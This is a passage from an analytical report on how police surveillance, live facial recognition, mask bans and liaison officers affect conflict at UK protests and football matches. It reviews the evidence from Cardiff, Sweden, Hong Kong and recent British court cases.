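The exceptions may not prevent confrontations either. According to Liberty, they apply only after an arrest or when the authorities decide whether to charge someone, so police could arrest a woman in a niqab who has done nothing illegal. Bystanders would see the arrest but not the later decision to drop the case.

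During the two London protests of 16 May 2026, police arrested someone for refusing to uncover their face. The new offence did not yet exist, so police must have used the older power. The arrest did not set off wider conflict, and Human Rights Watch's *New UK Law Includes Stifling New Protest Measures* (2026) describes both protests as largely peaceful.

### How the new ban has worked

The early evidence on the new offence is mixed. Kent Police used it in Dover on 25 July 2026, with a 24-hour order covering many local wards. The force said officers would ask people to remove face coverings and arrest those who refused. So in practice the new offence can work much like the old power, with a request before any arrest.

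Avon and Somerset Police's *Multiple arrests made following a protest in Bristol* (2026) gives more detail about a protest and counter-protest on 8 August. About 450 people took part and 300 officers were on duty. Commanders explained the law over loudhailers and gave people a chance to uncover their faces before officers took action. Police made ten arrests, six of them for concealing identity. Three of those six people were not suspected of anything else.

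Pockets of disorder broke out between officers and counter-protesters in Bristol. The commander, Karen Corrigan, linked this to people trying to push through the line between the two groups, and did not mention masks as a cause. One man was suspected of both concealing his identity and assaulting an emergency worker, but the police account doesn't make clear whether the alleged assault happened because officers had approached him about his face covering. Corrigan called the law "challenging" to enforce in a large crowd, though she said her commanders had seen fewer masks than at earlier protests.

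Protests in Portsmouth can be compared before and after police banned masks. *Why are far-right masked men protesting at British ports?* (Fox, 2026, for CNN) reports that hundreds of protesters in balaclavas blocked roads and clashed with police on the night of Sunday 6 September 2026, after a small boat carrying migrants landed on the coast. Police then announced a mask ban for the following weekend's protests, according to AFP's *Masks banned at planned UK protests*. On 12 September nobody in either group was masked, except a man on a mobility scooter who took off a plastic mask after officers spoke to him.

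Hits Radio's *Portsmouth protests appear to pass peacefully* reported shouting between the groups and one arrest for damage to a police vehicle, but *Portsmute susirėmė JK imigracijos priešininkai ir jų oponentai*, from the Lithuanian news site 15min, said hundreds of people from the two sides had clashed.

Even if the day was as calm as the police and crime commissioner said, the mask ban was only one of several changes. The second protest took place in daytime, and police knew about it in advance, gave each group its own place and had hundreds of officers there. The first protest followed the sudden arrival of a boat. Still, the comparison shows that a crowd with a recent history of violence can obey a mask ban without a mass confrontation, at least when it has several days' warning.

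Warning people about the ban in advance may matter a good deal, because they can leave the mask at home or decide not to go, rather than having to back down in public when an officer tells them about it. The Met was still using similar powers in October, when Cedar News' *London Police Authorise Face-Covering Removal Powers for Sunday’s Events* (2026) reported that officers could require people in part of the city to remove face coverings and could seize them. None of these accounts mentions live facial recognition (LFR), so they don't show how a crowd would react if police banned masks in order to scan faces.

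### Attacks on cameras in Hong Kong

On 24 August 2019, protesters in the Kwun Tong area of Hong Kong pulled down one of the city's new "smart" lampposts and damaged others because they feared that the cameras and sensors inside would identify them. The government said the posts collected information about traffic, weather and air quality and could not recognise faces. Police and protesters fought later that day, and police fired tear gas.

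The attacks on lampposts in Hong Kong are probably the clearest case of a crowd taking out its anger on monitoring equipment. They also show that people can act on what they believe a camera does, regardless of what it actually does. But the lampposts can't explain much of the conflict, because Hong Kong had already been through 11 weeks of protests, which began over a bill to allow extradition to mainland China. Police had used tear gas and rubber bullets in June, and in July a mob attacked passengers at Yuen Long station while, in many protesters' view, the police stood by. People who attacked the lampposts already saw the police as an opponent.

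In early October the government used emergency powers to ban masks at public gatherings. Thousands of people went out that evening, many of them masked, and some vandalised railway stations. The ban affected everyone who wanted to protest anonymously and gave them an obvious way to defy it together, so it is more likely than the lampposts to have provoked people. But an officer had shot a student in the chest three days earlier, and that would have brought people onto the streets anyway. The ban did not restore order, as violence continued for weeks, but nobody can say how much it added to the violence.

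The contrast with Portsmouth may have more to do with the state of the conflict than with the law. The Portsmouth ban covered one place for a short time after a single night of violence. The Hong Kong ban covered the whole city and came four months into a mass movement whose supporters no longer trusted the government.

### Staying away

Some people stay away because of surveillance. They can't then be involved in a clash, so this chilling effect could reduce disorder, though it is a serious loss to people who wanted to take part lawfully.

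The evidence that surveillance keeps people away from events is mostly indirect. Respondents to the 2019 London survey said whether they would avoid events with live facial recognition, but nobody checked whether they did. According to Knopp and Müller-Späth, some German courts have treated police filming as intimidating, and therefore as an interference with freedom of assembly. Those courts made a legal judgment about what filming may do and did not need to count how many people had stayed at home.

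Campaigners often make the same argument from examples. *Protesting in an Age of Government Surveillance* (2023), a briefing from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes how police in Phoenix, Arizona, used cameras, number plate readers and drones to follow the leaders of a peaceful Black Lives Matter protest for hours. That would understandably frighten people, but the example does not show how many stopped protesting.

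Ullrich and Knopp found that activists mostly adapt to cameras. This is good evidence about committed activists, who are the least likely to be frightened away. It is weaker evidence against a chilling effect, because researchers who talk to active protesters will rarely meet people who have stopped protesting.

No known experiment has compared protest attendance with and without live facial recognition. The study of unrest in China comes closest, but it counted events rather than people.

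Mask bans probably strengthen the chilling effect, because a nervous person can no longer compromise by attending with her face covered.

### Do moderates leave first?

Surveillance could also make a crowd more militant by keeping mainly peaceful people away. Some simple arithmetic shows when this would happen.

Suppose a march has M people who are ready to fight and P peaceful ones. Surveillance keeps away a share e of the first group and a share d of the second. The number of militants for each peaceful marcher changes from M / P to

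M(1 − e) / [P(1 − d)].

The militant share of a crowd rises whenever cameras keep away a larger proportion of other marchers than of militants. In a hypothetical march of 10,000 people, 200 are ready to fight. If cameras keep away 10% of the militants and 30% of everyone else, 180 militants remain in a crowd of 7,040. Their share rises from 2% to about 2.6%, although their number falls by 20.

Whether this raises the chance of conflict depends on what the peaceful majority does. If militants act on their own, 180 of them should cause slightly less trouble than 200. The missing moderates matter more if they would have restrained the others, as Scotland's football fans did in Bordeaux. Police may also be more likely to treat a smaller crowd with a higher share of masked or aggressive people as one dangerous group. But the ESIM also gives a reason to expect less conflict, because indiscriminate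 policing can win moderates over to the militants' side, and fewer moderates would be there.

Moderates may not be the first to leave, either. A peaceful teacher might worry about her job, but a violent man with an outstanding warrant has a stronger reason to avoid a camera that could identify him. Immigrants without secure status may stay away whatever their views on violence. Committed activists are more used to cameras, which supports the argument, but they are not necessarily ready to fight.

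Nobody seems to have shown that surveillance makes crowds more militant in this way. The second Unite the Kingdom rally was smaller and calmer than the first, but the much heavier policing makes it impossible to say whether a change in who came played any part. Attendance figures aren't enough to test the argument, which would require comparing the attitudes of people who attended with those of people who planned to but stayed away.

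### Protests, lawsuits and petitions

Many objections to scanning never lead to confrontation because people organise them in advance. A planned protest, like the one by masked fans in Cardiff, lets people express their anger without shouting at officers. Police also learn of the problem before the match starts.

Others have gone to court. South Wales Police used live facial recognition near a peaceful protest outside an arms fair in Cardiff in March 2018. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was there, sued the force with Liberty's support. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of the technology was unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The ruling forced police to write clearer rules but did not stop them from scanning crowds. In India, a petition about facial recognition at protests has gone to the Supreme Court.

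Lawsuits and petitions probably lower the risk of a clash on the day, because they move the dispute off the street and may lead to rules that people find easier to accept. They can also spread a grievance, as complaints about "two-tier" scanning may have done. A campaign that wins limits on scanning removes some of that grievance, but a defeat, such as the judicial review that the Met won, leaves its supporters with the grievance and one fewer peaceful way to pursue it.

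## Do liaison officers prevent more trouble than surveillance?

Liaison officers are police assigned to talk and negotiate with the crowd at an event. No known trial has compared them with cameras, so any comparison has to rely on two separate bodies of research. The liaison research deals more directly with conflict between crowds and police, but most of it consists of case studies by people who helped develop the method. Some of the camera research is better designed, but it mostly measures theft and thrown objects.

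### What liaison officers do

Sweden's dialogue police are the best-known example. Before a protest, they talk to the organisers about sensitive matters such as route and timing. Pearson and Stott compare them to outside mediators, and say the officers may spend more time putting the protesters' case to police commanders than putting the commanders' case to protesters. During the event they stay in the crowd, in uniforms that identify them as dialogue police, and try to negotiate a new agreement if something unexpected happens. Afterwards they follow up complaints and keep in touch with the organisers until the next event.

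Dialogue police don't try to detect or prosecute crimes, because people are unlikely to confide in an officer who may arrest them. Many of the first dialogue officers had trained as negotiators, and colleagues often felt that these officers were breaking the norms of police work.

A dispute over smoking in English football shows what talking can achieve. At a match in 2018, visiting fans asked stewards to open the exit gates at half-time so they could smoke outside, as their own club allowed. The stewards refused, some fans tried to open the gates, and police used pepper spray. Planners then classed the next season's match as high risk. But the officer responsible for the home club had brought commanders, club officials and fans together to discuss what went wrong, and had got to know the visiting fans' representatives. He persuaded the planners to lower the rating, the club let fans smoke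 outside, and there were no clashes. Live facial recognition (LFR) might have found a banned supporter in that crowd, but it could not have shown that fans wanted to smoke outside.

Liaison is part of a wider method that Reicher and colleagues developed from the ESIM. It has four principles:

- Educate: officers learn who is coming, what they want to do and what would offend them.
- Facilitate: police help people do the lawful things they came to do, even if others in the crowd are causing trouble.
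- Communicate: police explain what they are doing and keep talking when tension rises.
- Differentiate: police respond to what particular people do and don't punish the whole crowd for it.

The principles correspond to steps in the ESIM. Facilitation reduces disputes over what the crowd is entitled to do, and differentiation avoids giving everyone a shared grievance. Communication makes people more likely to think police action is fair, and officers need some education about the crowd to do any of this well. Of the four principles, LFR can help only with differentiation.

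### How police came to adopt it

British police learned almost the opposite approach for much of the 1980s. In 1981, the year of the Brixton riots, chief officers adopted most of the public order manual of the colonial police in Hong Kong. *Police 'Atmotechnics'*, a study of British manuals and training materials from 1983 to 2016, describes a tactic from the resulting handbook in which officers beat their shields with truncheons to raise their own morale and show their strength. They did this in 1984 at Orgreave, where police fought striking miners outside a coking plant.

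Sweden changed how it policed crowds after riots at an international summit in Gothenburg in 2001, when police fired more than 150 rounds of live ammunition. An official inquiry followed, and from about 2005 Swedish police used a new national method that combined mobile riot squads with dialogue units.

In Britain the change followed the death of Ian Tomlinson, a newspaper seller, in April 2009. He was walking home through a demonstration in central London when an officer hit him with a baton and pushed him over, and he died soon afterwards from internal bleeding. A senior officer blamed an unrelated heart attack until The Guardian obtained video of the push. The police inspectorate then reviewed how forces handled protest.

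Its second report, *Adapting to Protest*, told police to stop teaching mob psychology and adopt the social identity approach, which includes the ESIM. It said policing by consent was "easily eroded by premature displays" of riot gear, and it devoted a chapter to communication. It also found that the officers who were supposed to talk to protesters had come to focus on gathering intelligence about them.

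South Yorkshire Police, with Clifford Stott's help, set up the first British liaison teams for a Liberal Democrat conference in Sheffield. By 2015 most British forces had similar teams. But the national guidance mentioned only protest, so commanders who relied on liaison teams at marches rarely used them at football matches.

Other countries brought dialogue into football policing sooner than England and Wales, where guidance did not put engagement at the centre until 2021. In 2012 Stockholm split its supporter police into intelligence officers and dialogue officers. Denmark created "event police", who talk to fans but may also use a little force, such as pushing two people apart. Pearson and Stott report that football disorder in Denmark fell significantly over the next few years, though they give no figures.

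### Cardiff City

The study most often cited for liaison in football concerns Cardiff City, whose fans had a long record of disorder. After riots in May 2001 and June 2002, South Wales Police, the club, the fans and the council agreed to try a different approach. Officers made more effort to help fans enjoy the match and to talk to known troublemakers. The force's football unit also began informally assigning enforcement and liaison to different officers.

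| | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests of Cardiff fans, home and away | 194 in 2002/03 | Less than half as many in 2004/05 |
| Significant incidents that police recorded | 14 in 2002/03 | 5 in 2004/05, none at the home ground |
| Police officers used at the home ground over the season | About 1,716 in 2001/02 | 946 in 2005/06 |

The University of Liverpool's summary, *Study identifies best approach to policing football matches* (2011), reports that arrests and policing costs fell by 50%. Drawing on the ESIM, Stott and his colleagues think this happened because fans came to see the police as legitimate, so the hooligans who still turned up could no longer persuade others to join in.

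The fall is impressive, but other things could have caused some of it. The scheme began just after two riots, when trouble was likely to ease anyway. Cardiff also had more fans under banning orders than any club except Leeds United, so the courts may have removed some of the people who would have started fights. Arrests may also have fallen partly because the officers decided to talk more.

The timing of the research is another weakness. Researchers observed 23 Cardiff matches over three seasons, but they started in 2006, after most of the decline. For the earlier years they depended on records from the police, who were running the scheme.

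The away matches are better evidence, because the same fans met police forces that used different methods. Where the local police talked to fans and tried to accommodate them, matches usually passed without serious conflict, often at grounds where Cardiff fans had rioted in earlier seasons. Most of the major incidents that still happened were where police relied on deterrence and were less willing to talk. Some forces may have chosen deterrence because they expected more trouble, but that can't easily explain why trouble fell at grounds where Cardiff fans had rioted before.

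Cardiff's arrest figures have also stayed low. Pearson and Stott wrote in 2022 that they had been among the lowest of any major club for about a decade. A decade of low arrests is harder to put down to luck than one quiet season, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from liaison rather than from banning orders or changes in who goes to football.

### Spotters and liaison officers

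English football already had spotters, police officers who know a club's fans, travel with them, and watch and identify those whom police consider a risk. Under national guidance, they were to gather intelligence and build trust with supporters. Pearson and Stott argue that these two jobs conflict, because spotters collect the evidence that gets fans banned, and those fans then don't want to talk to them.

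Some spotters both watch fans and liaise with them. Before a local derby, around 200 "risk" fans were waiting at a station for a special train to the away end when they began moving towards another platform. The train from that platform would have stopped first beside the home turnstiles. The spotters persuaded them to wait for the right train. Otherwise, police would probably have assumed the group was trying to evade them and rushed officers in to block it. Fans who recognise an officer may listen to him even if his usual job is to watch them.

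West Yorkshire Police and West Midlands Police have also tried using protest-style liaison teams at matches, sometimes in place of other officers. Observers saw some clear successes. After one match, riot-trained officers stood along the road and could hear only snippets of conversation as the crowd went by. Liaison officers walking with the fans noticed two small groups arguing and stepped between them when two men moved to attack. At another match, liaison officers organised taxis to take fans to the ground, so police did not have to escort a large crowd through the city centre.

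The trials also had problems. At one, senior officers sent the liaison teams out without the blue bibs that distinguish them from other police, so fans did not know who they were. Some commanders gave the teams unsuitable tasks. Spotters often saw the teams as a threat to their own jobs, and in some operations the teams replaced officers whom commanders wanted for riot duty.

A special West Midlands unit dealt with young fans who insulted visiting supporters during matches and clashed with them outside. Its sergeant and six constables combined riot training, liaison skills and experience as spotters. They stood between the two sets of fans, tried to calm arguments and told people when they were going too far. Within a few months, arrests after matches had fallen by more than 80%, according to the club's police officer.

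This figure is weak evidence of how much violence the unit prevented. Its officers deliberately favoured talking to people over arresting them, and Pearson and Stott give neither the number of arrests the percentage is based on nor a comparison with another club. The force was also running a scheme to steer risk fans away from offending, which might have reduced arrests. And because the unit included spotters, we can't tell from its results whether liaison works better than spotting.

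None of the trials randomly assigned liaison officers or spotters to matches. The observers' accounts suggest that liaison officers are better at settling small disputes inside a crowd, while spotters know more about who is in it. Police may already have partly merged the two roles, since the 2021 guidance replaced the spotter with an "operational football officer".

### When Stockholm's supporter police were away

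Mikael Priks, the economist who studied cameras in Swedish stadiums, also studied what happened when Stockholm temporarily lost its supporter police. Police moved the unit to other duties for part of October 2001, after the 11 September attacks, and again from January to early April 2005, after the Indian Ocean tsunami. Because neither disaster was related to Swedish sport, Poutvaara and Priks (2006) treated the two absences as natural experiments in *Hooliganism in the Shadow of the 9/11 Terrorist Attack and the Tsunami*.

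Researchers counted violent incidents that hooligans had reported themselves, so the figures did not depend on an officer seeing a fight. They then compared games involving Stockholm clubs with games between clubs from elsewhere.

| | Football, October 2001 | Ice hockey, early 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each period compared | 16 days | Half a season |
| Usual number of incidents involving Stockholm clubs | 0.55 | 0.96 |
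| Incidents while the unit was away | 2 | 4 |
| Incidents at other games in the same period | 0 | 0 |

Violence involving Stockholm clubs was roughly four times its usual level on both occasions. Both increases were statistically significant, but they rest on six incidents in total. In football, the estimates imply that Stockholm games had one more incident than other games in each of the four neighbouring periods and two more while the unit was away, a difference of one incident. The hockey result is stronger. However, hockey violence also jumped the following autumn, when the unit was back at work, even at games that involved no Stockholm club, so 2005 may simply have been a bad year.

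Even so, the two absences came in different years, affected different sports and produced changes in the same direction. That makes it fairly likely that the unit was preventing some violence, although the size of its effect is very uncertain.

It is unclear which part of the unit's work mattered. The title of the published version, *The effect of police intelligence on group violence*, suggests it was intelligence, and Poutvaara and Priks (2009) call the officers the Stockholm Sport Intelligence and Tactical Unit. Stockholm did not create separate dialogue officers for football until 2012. Before then, according to Pearson and Stott, the supporter police had poor relations with the more difficult fans because they also gathered evidence, made arrests and sought bans.

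The study therefore supports targeted intelligence more than dialogue. Officers who knew the hooligans may have prevented fights by finding out where they would happen, or simply by being recognised. Some of what they knew presumably came from talking to people, so dialogue may have contributed, but the study can't separate its effect from that of intelligence.

This result is useful for judging the provocation claim because it suggests that police can watch particular people closely and reduce violence. But the incidents were mostly clashes among hooligans, so the study doesn't show whether the unit made ordinary fans less likely to turn on the police.

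### Is liaison a friendlier way to contain protest?

Critics object that police may use friendly officers to control a protest rather than to help it. *Police 'Atmotechnics'* traces this idea through the 2016 training materials. Liaison officers soften the mood of a crowd and report on how people are reacting to the police. On this view, talking to protesters can make it easier for police to use force, because commanders can try more forceful or controversial tactics and quickly find out whether the crowd will put up with them.

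The criticism is plausible and fits the ESIM rather well, since force is less likely to unite a crowd that broadly trusts the police. But manuals show what trainers want officers to do, which may differ from what officers actually do. A commander who learns that a tactic will enrage people may also decide against it, so the same report from a liaison officer could prevent a police charge or help one succeed.

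Police and protesters can also disagree about what counts as helping. Officers may offer a march a convenient route when its organisers want to block a road. If the organisers refuse, police can present them as unreasonable. Liaison can resolve a misunderstanding, like the one about smoking, more easily than a conflict of aims.

Some groups refuse to talk to liaison officers. During the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow in 2021, a campaign urged activists not to speak to them. On the main march, which drew about 100,000 people, liaison officers approached a group of perhaps 100 to 150 young communists, who rebuffed them. Police surrounded the group, and the liaison officers largely gave up trying to talk to it. The group set off flares as it marched, and when some of its members stopped at a junction, police contained them there. The march otherwise passed almost without incident. Liaison worked,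 or at least did no harm, with people who probably posed little risk, but it failed with the group that police were worried about.

Liaison might also reach protest organisations but not the wider crowd. Before the 2014 G20 summit in Brisbane, liaison officers negotiated with registered protest groups up to 18 months ahead. Police also had about 6,000 officers and greatly expanded powers of search and arrest. In a survey of 66 people at the protests, those who identified more strongly with protesters in general saw the police as more threatening, and those who felt more threatened were more likely to think violence justified. People who identified more strongly with their own protest group did not show the same pattern. The survey was small and measured everything at the same time, so feeling threatened might have led people to identify with other protesters rather than the reverse. But it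 suggests that months of good relations with each group's leaders don't necessarily prevent the broader sense of "us" among protesters that the ESIM describes.

Another limit is that British liaison officers usually withdraw from protests when trouble starts, because using force could lose them the crowd's trust. People then face riot police instead of the officers they know. In football, Pearson and Stott favour the Danish practice, in which officers stay and may use low-level force.

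### Who evaluated it?

Most of the favourable evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Stott helped set up liaison teams in South Yorkshire, London and Sussex. He and Pearson studied English matches through ENABLE, a project in which researchers, police officers, club officials and fan organisations observed matches together. Djurgården, a Stockholm club, paid for some of the early work in Sweden. The team that wrote about dialogue in Swedish football (Havelund, Williams and colleagues, 2019) included the operational manager of ENABLE's Swedish branch and one of its founders, who also works for Djurgården.

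Working with the police lets researchers attend briefings and question commanders, and Pearson and Stott do report failures, such as the missing blue bibs. But they also helped design the method, chose which matches to describe and judged whether an argument would have become a fight if a liaison officer hadn't stepped in. An independent team might have been less sure about that last judgment.

The lack of control groups is a more serious problem than the researchers' motives. In most of the studies, even honest observers had no way to tell what would have happened without liaison officers.

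### Comparing the evidence

| | How researchers tested it | What they found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison at Cardiff City | Before and after, and between host forces | Arrests and incidents more than halved | Began after two riots, alongside many bans |
| Liaison teams at English matches | Observation | Officers settled some disputes early | No comparison matches |
| Stockholm's supporter police | Two sudden absences | About four times the usual violence while they were away | Six incidents, and a unit focused on intelligence |
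| Cameras in Swedish stadiums | Installation at different times, for reasons unrelated to trouble | About 65% fewer incidents of throwing objects | Says little about conflict with police |
| Cameras in streets and stations | Random or accidental differences in timing | Less theft, mostly no fall in violence | Few crowds, no protests |

The camera studies have stronger designs than the liaison studies, because chance or bureaucracy decided who got the cameras. The supporter police study has a similarly good design but covers far fewer incidents. The outcomes in the liaison studies match the question more closely, though. The Cardiff research examined whether fans fought each other or the police and what the fans thought of the officers, while the camera studies mostly counted coins on a pitch or wallets stolen on a train.

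Priks (2024), in *What is the effect of police interventions and surveillance cameras on crime?*, concludes that Sweden's supporter police and its stadium cameras were both effective. He also cites a study from Gothenburg in which cameras reduced violence in disadvantaged areas. Studies usually find that cameras do little about violence, so this is an exception, though it doesn't concern crowds. Priks wants police and researchers to run randomised experiments together.

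A randomised trial of liaison would have to be large. Swedish police recorded disorder outside the stadium at roughly one in ten league games. Researchers would need about 430 matches with liaison officers and 430 without to have a good chance of detecting a fall to one in twenty, and more if they added a group with live facial recognition. The Championship, England's second division, plays 552 matches a season, so a trial across several divisions is feasible. Researchers should probably assign whole clubs rather than single matches, because fans who get on with liaison officers one week may behave better the next, even if no liaison officers are there.

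Until someone runs such a trial, the choice depends on the kind of trouble police expect. Cameras have better evidence of discouraging people from throwing things in a stadium, where police can find them afterwards. Officers who know the hooligans seem the better choice for planned fights. For a dispute between a crowd and the police, liaison looks more promising than either, because somebody can change the route, open the gate or explain the delay. That judgement rests more on the ESIM and Cardiff's away matches than on any measured comparison.

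Comparing costs doesn't settle the question either. Priks reports that cameras reduced trouble in Swedish stadiums at relatively low cost. Pearson and Stott estimate that the Cardiff approach has saved millions of pounds in policing, but acknowledge that nobody can measure the savings.

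## Can police combine liaison with surveillance?

Most British police forces had liaison teams by 2015. In March 2026, only 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition (LFR), according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. No known study has compared how well liaison officers do their job at events with and without LFR cameras. The closest evidence is about officers who had to win people's trust while gathering intelligence on them.

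### Officers who both talk and watch

Before 2009, British police sent Forward Intelligence Teams of two or three uniformed officers into protests. The national training manual told them to "establish a dialogue with individuals and groups" to collect intelligence. Pearson and Stott describe how the teams came to work mainly on surveillance, and how protest groups accused them of harassing peaceful people. Protesters increasingly saw the teams as illegitimate, so the officers could not have the conversations they were meant to hold. British liaison teams grew out of the inspectorate's attempt to fix this.

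Activists remained suspicious after the teams were gone, as the campaign against talking to liaison officers at COP26 shows. They have some reason to be. Hadjimatheou writes that police passed personal details of environmental activists and union organisers to companies, which used them to keep people out of work, in some cases for decades. In 2013 a judge found that officers had illegally made protesters give their details and be filmed before letting them out of a police cordon. None of this involved LFR, so scanning may change little for people who already refuse to talk to the police. It could matter more to those who are undecided.

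Football has a similar problem. Pearson and Stott interviewed representatives of supporters' groups, most of whom got on well with their local football officers. One described occasional tension when police seemed to expect a "tip off" about particular fans or likely trouble. The representative thought they would lose their standing with other supporters, and might be at risk themselves, if they named people. Police would lose too, because a representative is useful to them only while fans trust that person. The damage would probably be similar if fans suspected their representatives of helping police identify people for a watchlist.

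Surveillance could even reduce what police know. At Cardiff City, fans who trusted the spotters gave them more and better information, and the force then felt able to send fewer officers. Pearson and Stott also saw some football officers hold back reports about the movements of "risk" fans because they expected commanders to misread the information and send too many police. A live facial recognition alert goes to an operator who may know nothing about the person except why they are on the watchlist.

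### Can liaison officers work beside cameras?

Critics of combining the two can argue that surveillance contradicts the liaison officer's message. The officer tells marchers that the police are there to help them protest, while a camera van round the corner checks whether each of them is wanted. The crowd may not care that different units do these jobs, and may decide that the van shows what the police really think.

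Supporters can reply that a narrow watchlist lets police leave everyone else alone. If the software looks for ten violent people, commanders can keep riot units out of sight, and liaison officers don't have to memorise faces or report on the people they talk to. The cameras would then help police apply the principle of differentiation, which seems to have helped keep the peace in Lisbon.

This would work only if police cut back on other measures, and they haven't so far. At Notting Hill Carnival and near the 2026 Unite the Kingdom rally, the Met added live facial recognition to very large conventional operations. The supporters' argument describes a possible use of the technology more than current practice.

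The argument also assumes that police keep talking and scanning separate, which new equipment may make harder. Wilding and Dathan reported in *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (2026) that at least one force has discussed running facial recognition on live video from officers' body cameras and using drones to identify people at protests. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, also expects the technology to spread to body cameras and drones. If a liaison officer wore a body camera with facial recognition, it could check the face of anyone who stopped to talk to him, and activists would be right to see him as an intelligence gatherer. Police could avoid this by publicly banning liaison officers from using facial recognition.

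### Who is on the watchlist?

Police watchlists can include people who are not suspected of anything. Big Brother Watch's *A guide to facial recognition at protests* (2023) lists victims, witnesses, people who might harm themselves and associates of suspects. Liberty says its journalists found that police had included hundreds of children, some as young as 12. Big Brother Watch also reports that Northamptonshire Police announced that LFR at the 2023 Silverstone Grand Prix weekend would target "illegal protests". Protesters could easily think this was aimed at them, whereas even people who distrust the police might accept a search for someone wanted for a stabbing.

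A shorter list also means fewer mistaken stops, because the software compares each face with fewer pictures. At the National Physical Laboratory's estimated rate, a list of 18,000 would produce about nine false alerts in a crowd of 50,000. If the rate falls in proportion to the length of the list, as the laboratory assumed when it scaled its own results, a list of 180 would produce about one false alert in every 11 such events. But the software would still scan all 50,000 people, so a shorter list would not address objections to the scan itself.

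A short watchlist can also include the wrong people. Pearson and Stott found that fans whom police had labelled a "risk" rarely lost the label, even after years without trouble, and that simply associating with other risk fans could count as evidence for a banning order. Under national guidance from 2021, officers should grade fans by current intelligence instead. Police using a watchlist built on the old labels could punish people for what they did, or whom they knew, a decade ago.

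Surveillance could also miss the cause of the trouble. At one match Pearson and Stott observed, 40 to 45 visiting fans left the railway station by a side exit without the police noticing. After the final whistle they walked into a road full of home supporters, who attacked them, and the fight lasted several minutes. A watchlist might have flagged some of those fans if police already had their pictures. But the immediate problem was that rival fans were on the same road, and an officer who had met the visitors at the station could have warned them to go another way.

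### What organisers know, and where the cameras stand

Big Brother Watch says police typically give 24 hours' notice before scanning a large event but don't guarantee it. This notice tells people about the cameras but leaves organisers almost no time to object or change their plans.

The evidence for consulting people earlier comes from football. Police in Merseyside and Greater Manchester met Liverpool and Manchester United supporters' groups over several years, and Pearson and Stott believe the meetings helped reduce confrontation at one of the riskiest fixtures in the country. The meetings were not about live facial recognition. Supporters' representatives elsewhere complained that police were defensive and that meetings usually took place on "police territory".

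Many forces also ask supporters' groups to pass on police messages. A group that announces cameras it had no say in may look like part of the police, so consultation will probably help only if organisers can change something, such as where a van is parked or which kinds of people are on the watchlist.

Where police put cameras affects whether people can attend without being scanned. Statewatch reports that in May 2026 the Met put its cameras where people going to the rally were likely to pass, but away from the march itself. Marchers could take part without being scanned, which probably reduced resentment, but most of them never passed a camera. A camera van at the only entrance would scan nearly everyone, but people would have to be scanned or go home.

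An entrance without facial recognition gives people a real choice only if officers don't treat those who use it as suspicious, as some officers did with people who avoided the cameras in the Romford trials. Wanted people can use it too, so police would have to give up some arrests.

### Comparable events and consistent rules

Supporters of Robinson and of Carnival have both accused the Met of scanning their event and sparing others. Without notes on its decisions not to scan, the force can't easily show that it applied the same test to each. If police wrote down a short reason for each large event, whether they scanned it or not, liaison officers could show it to organisers.

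Webster said the operations he had recently observed showed "differences in practice between police forces". Football fans would notice these differences sooner than most people, because they visit a different force's area every other week.

### Deleting data and counting people

British police already delete the biometric data of people whose faces don't match a watchlist. Holgate and Farbey (2026) add in their judgment on the Met's policy, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, that the system blurs unmatched faces in the images officers see. Police could show organisers that screen before an event, which might convince them of this more than a sign would.

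The ordinary video is a bigger problem. Police can keep it for weeks and search it against the national database, which POST says holds more than 16.5 million facial records. The German protesters whom Ullrich studied were uneasy partly because they didn't know what happened to the footage. A promise to delete the video within days unless it shows a crime would address that fear, which deleting the templates doesn't. It would also weaken deterrence, because a bottle thrower whom nobody reported at once might escape.

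Counting people is the easiest kind of surveillance to combine with liaison. If liaison officers received a warning that a street was filling up, they could explain the danger and suggest another way before police needed to form a line across the road. Earlier warnings might have helped at the September 2025 rally, where the crowd ran out of space, though nobody can know.

JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants new legislation to cover tools that monitor groups or draw inferences about them, as well as tools that identify individuals. Clear rules might reassure people that cameras used to count them will not later be used to identify them. But in Hong Kong, protesters pulled down lampposts even though the government said they could not recognise faces. People would find it easier to trust cameras that physically can't capture a usable face, for example because they point straight down,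 than a promise about software.

### What British courts have decided

Two cases set most of the current law on live facial recognition (LFR) in England and Wales. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal decided that South Wales Police's rules lacked the "quality of law" that the European Convention on Human Rights requires. Under the Convention, the state may interfere with privacy, expression or assembly only under rules that people can read and whose effects they can foresee. The rules must not leave so much discretion that the outcome depends on the will of whoever applies them.

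The second case began near London Bridge station in February 2024, when LFR misidentified Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old Black man, as his brother, who was on bail over a suspected serious assault on Thompson. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who often attends protests. The Met rewrote its policy in September 2024, and they then challenged the new version. Thompson later received a settlement over the original claim.

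They lost on 21 April 2026. 5 Essex Chambers' *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails* (2026), a summary from the barristers' chambers of one of the Met's lawyers, sets out how the High Court answered their arguments:

| Argument against the policy | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Officers can call almost anywhere a "crime hotspot" | The area must be in the top quarter for crime, or for rising crime, judged on the force's collective knowledge |
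| Police can scan places with no link to the people they want | The policy requires a link |
| Scanning could discourage political protest | The policy makes officers consider this and need not list every situation |
| Police could scan ethnic minority areas disproportionately | The claimants had not developed this argument |

The court decided less than this list may suggest. Holgate and Farbey stressed that they were not judging the merits of LFR, and the claimants had not argued that any particular use was disproportionate. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow approach left significant questions unanswered. Someone could still challenge the scanning of a specific march as disproportionate, or bring a full case about discrimination. The claimants have said they will appeal.

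### Planned legislation

Parliament has never passed a law specifically about police use of facial recognition. The government consulted on one between December 2025 and February 2026 and published its plans on 4 November. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a new law would allow police to use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. Forces would have to follow a code of practice, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules.

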